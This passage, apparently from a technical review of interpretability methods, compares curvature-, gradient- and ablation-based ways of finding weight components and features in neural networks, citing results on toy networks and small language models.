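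With 1,024 groups, coactivation did best on the test sequences, with the smallest area. The area was larger by 0.011 for both K-FAC and Fisher cosine, and by 0.013 for the tangent-field measure. These differences are large, since the average area on the validation sequences was 0.008. The control that ignores direction did better than all three, with an area only 0.007 larger than coactivation's.

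In tests of two specific behaviours, closing brackets and choosing possessive pronouns, deleting the groups chosen by coactivation lowered the log-probability of the correct token by 7 to 8 more than deleting the groups chosen by K-FAC or the tangent-field measure. For the prompt "the businesswoman returned to", turning off every group lowered the log-probability of "her". Turning only the coactivation groups back on recovered 99.9% of that loss, while the groups chosen by the other two measures recovered almost none.

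Mayner also found that deleting the coactivation groups disrupted unrelated text more. These groups may contain components that many behaviours need, which would make them look more necessary and more sufficient for the two behaviours he tested.

In language models, Bushnaq and colleagues count two components as coactive only if the model needs both at the same token. This count would miss the connection between an attention mechanism's query and key components if the mechanism uses them at different tokens.

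### Finding components from gradients

Other researchers have used local derivatives to find the components themselves. The behavioural loss has no gradient at the trained weights, so Chrisman and colleagues compare the network's output on one input with its output on a second, randomly chosen input. The gradient of the difference shows which weight changes would move the first output towards the second. Their method learns a set of weight directions, which they call subnetworks, a few of which can approximately rebuild the gradient for any input.

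They tested this on toy networks in which each input should have its own mechanism:

| What the network computes | Subnetworks allowed | Error in rebuilding the gradients | Inputs matched by a subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies 5 inputs through 2 hidden units | 5 | 19% | All 5 |
| Mixes 10 inputs into 10 outputs through 5 hidden units | 10 | 6.4% | All 10 |
| Squares 5 inputs, using 4 hidden layers | 5 | 32% | All 5 |

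In the second network, each input contributes to the outputs with known coefficients. Chrisman and colleagues estimated these coefficients from the subnetworks, and the estimates had a squared correlation of 0.92 with the true values. In another network, 30 inputs were arranged in six groups of five, and the inputs in each group switched on and off together. The researchers allowed eight subnetworks, of which six matched the groups and two went unused.

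The error was a poor guide to whether the method had found the right parts. It was highest for the squaring network, where the method still separated all five functions while using an average of only half a subnetwork per input. In the network with grouped inputs, rank-1 subnetworks rebuilt the gradients almost as well as rank-5 ones, although the underlying mechanisms should have rank 5.

Moving the weights along one subnetwork mainly changed the outputs for its own input, though larger moves in the squaring network began to affect other outputs. The subnetworks are directions in which the weights could move. They don't have to add up to the existing weights, so they don't show how much of the network each mechanism accounts for. Chrisman and colleagues also warn that the method depends on local gradients being a good guide to larger changes.

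When applied to one attention block of an 8-million-weight language model, the method produced 100 subnetworks. Many seemed to have a recognisable role, such as completing a stock phrase, but the error was 40% and there were no known mechanisms to compare the subnetworks with.

Lin looked for features instead of weight components. She used the empirical neural tangent kernel, JJᵀ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, for all the inputs. Each eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue corresponds to a weight direction along which the behavioural loss curves, as in the earlier small-batch calculation. Each eigenvector is also a pattern over inputs, and Lin compared these patterns with known features.

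Her first network added two numbers, a and b, modulo 29. Its known algorithm uses sines and cosines at 14 frequencies, which makes 28 features for a, 28 for b and 28 for their sum. The top eigenvalues fell into two blocks of 56. On a scale where 28 means a perfect match, the first block scored 27.5 with the features of a, and the second scored 26.5 with the features of the sum. Random vectors scored about 1.8.

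The first block matched just as clearly before training because it follows from how the network encodes its inputs, so it is not evidence of a learned mechanism. The second block is better evidence because its match with the sum features was small at first and rose fastest as the network began to answer unseen examples correctly.

Lin found similar matches in a small transformer that used only two frequencies. Groups of eigenvectors from different layers scored between 3.86 and 3.97 out of 4, compared with at most 0.16 for random vectors. These scores compare whole spaces, so rotating the eigenvectors within a group would not change them. The eigenvectors therefore located the space containing the features but did not necessarily separate the features from one another.

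Lin compared the kernel with principal components of activations in Gemma-3-270M, a small language model. She chose the best direction for each of 14 grammatical features on half the data and tested it on the other half. The kernel did better on 13 features. Its AUC was 0.994 for nouns and 0.80 for plurals, compared with 0.964 and 0.72 for principal components. Lin notes that her results are correlational because she did not intervene on the directions.

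### From attributions to ablations

Parameter decomposition began with the attribution-based method of *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, which learns components that add up to the network's weights. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones, and trains them to reproduce the network's output. It also penalises complicated components.

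*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced this method for three reasons. Each component took as much memory as the whole network. The results depended heavily on the number of components kept, and nobody knows the right number in advance for a real model. Gradient attributions are also local approximations, so they often estimate the effect of an ablation poorly.

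The new method splits each matrix into rank-one components and trains small networks to predict each component's causal importance. If the prediction is 0.3, the method multiplies the component by a random number between 0.3 and 1. With all its components scaled this way, the original network must still give the same output. A penalty pushes the predicted importances towards zero, so a component keeps a high value only if shrinking it would change the output.

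Random scaling tests components in many combinations, so two components whose effects cancel both count as important, although deleting them together would change nothing.

The table compares the two methods on toy models of superposition. Alignment is the average cosine similarity between each true column and the closest component's matching column, and size is the ratio of their lengths. Both should be 1.

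| Network | Attributions: alignment | Attributions: size | Random ablations: alignment | Random ablations: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.89 | 1.000 | 0.99 |
| 40 inputs, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.94 | 1.000 | 1.01 |

The attribution method already found the right directions, but its components were 6–11% too small. It failed when the researchers added an identity matrix in the middle of the network. The ablation method still recovered the columns in that case, with an alignment of 1.000. The two methods differ in several ways, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from replacing gradients with ablations.

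The methods also gave different results for the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. Both found one component per function in the input matrix. In the output matrix, the attribution method found about 100 separate components, while the ablation method found 50 that acted together as a single mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues had been unsure which answer to expect and now favour the single mechanism, so the correct answer may be partly a matter of judgement even in a toy network.

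Random ablations rarely include the most damaging combination of components. The adversarial version of the test, which Bushnaq and colleagues used on their language model, searches for that combination. The KL divergence from the original model rose from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 25 after 160, so ablating the wrong combination of supposedly unimportant components could still ruin the output.

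Repeating the decomposition with another random seed also gave rather different components. The average cosine similarity between each rank-one component and its closest match was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, a mismatch with one of them is weaker evidence against a curvature method than a mismatch with the agreed answer for a toy network.

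### What an average leaves out

Gradients did well when researchers kept a separate one for each input, as Chrisman and colleagues did. Curvature averaged over the data did badly in Mayner's test, probably because averaging discards information about which directions matter for which inputs. Directions often belong to one mechanism because they matter for the same inputs.

An example network has one output and three weight directions, a, b and c. The table gives the derivative of the output along each direction for four inputs.

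| Input | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network is sensitive to a and b on the same two inputs and to c on the other two, but the average curvature is ½ along every direction. The interaction between a and b averages (1 − 1)/4 = 0, and the other interactions are also zero. The averaged matrix is therefore half the identity. Its eigenvectors could be any three perpendicular directions, and it gives no reason to group a with b instead of c, even with more inputs of the same kind.

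The curvature on each input separately does distinguish c from a and b. Across the four inputs, it is (1, 1, 0, 0) along both a and b, and (0, 0, 1, 1) along c. The cosine similarity of these lists is 1 for a and b and 0 for a and c.

Mayner's results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because coactivation differs from Fisher cosine both in tracking individual inputs and in using ablations instead of derivatives. Grouping the same components by how their curvature varies from input to input would help separate the two explanations.

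### Keeping curvature separate for each example

A defender of curvature can reply that nothing requires the averaging. Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, compute a Fisher information matrix F(x) for every example x and approximate it as

F(x) ≈ Σ Wⱼ(x)hⱼhⱼᵀ.

All examples share the directions hⱼ, and the nonnegative weights Wⱼ(x) measure how much each example depends on each direction. Unlike the eigenvectors of an averaged matrix, the directions don't have to be perpendicular. In the three-direction example, this method would find (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), up to their length. It would separate c from a and b but describe the joint use of a and b with two components, so someone would still have to group those two components.

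Matena and Raffel applied the method to a language model with 360 million weights. Human judges saw a common theme in the top examples for 78% of components on a topic classification task and 90% on trivia questions, compared with 3% and 1% of random sets of examples.

The researchers also moved the weights along a component's direction and used KL divergence to measure how much the predictions changed on the component's top examples and on random examples. The table gives the ratio of the two changes.

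| Task | Per-example Fisher | Same method with one gradient per example | Clustering of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 16.5 | 16.9 | 3.8 |
| Topic | 22.0 | 25.5 | 14.2 |
| Intent | 12.5 | 15.5 | 10.4 |
| Trivia | 45.1 | 51.1 | 33.0 |

The directions clearly matter most for the examples assigned to them. However, a single gradient for the predicted answer gave slightly more selective changes than the full Fisher information. The Fisher version was better at finding influences that don't show in the predicted answer. On the intent task, which has 151 classes, 20.5% of the Fisher version's components had top examples that shared a correct label but not a prediction, compared with 1.8% when using one gradient per example and none with clustering.

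In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) gives curvature a smaller role. He computed a gradient for each of 5,000 documents used to fine-tune a 4-billion-weight Gemma model, and used EK-FAC to rescale the gradients so that steep directions would not dominate. He then looked for a set of 500 directions, or atoms, from which each gradient could be rebuilt using only a few. Moving the weights along one atom raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%.

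Most of the atoms were much less clear. Rosser measured the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of each atom's top documents, and only 43 of the 500 atoms scored above 0.1. The bulleted-list atom scored just above this, at 0.103, while an atom for yes-or-no answers scored 0.65 but raised the share of such answers by only 12 percentage points. Gradient similarity therefore predicted poorly how well an atom controlled behaviour. Controlling behaviour is also weaker evidence than recovering a known mechanism, because a direction that produces bulleted lists may not be the one the model normally uses to write them.
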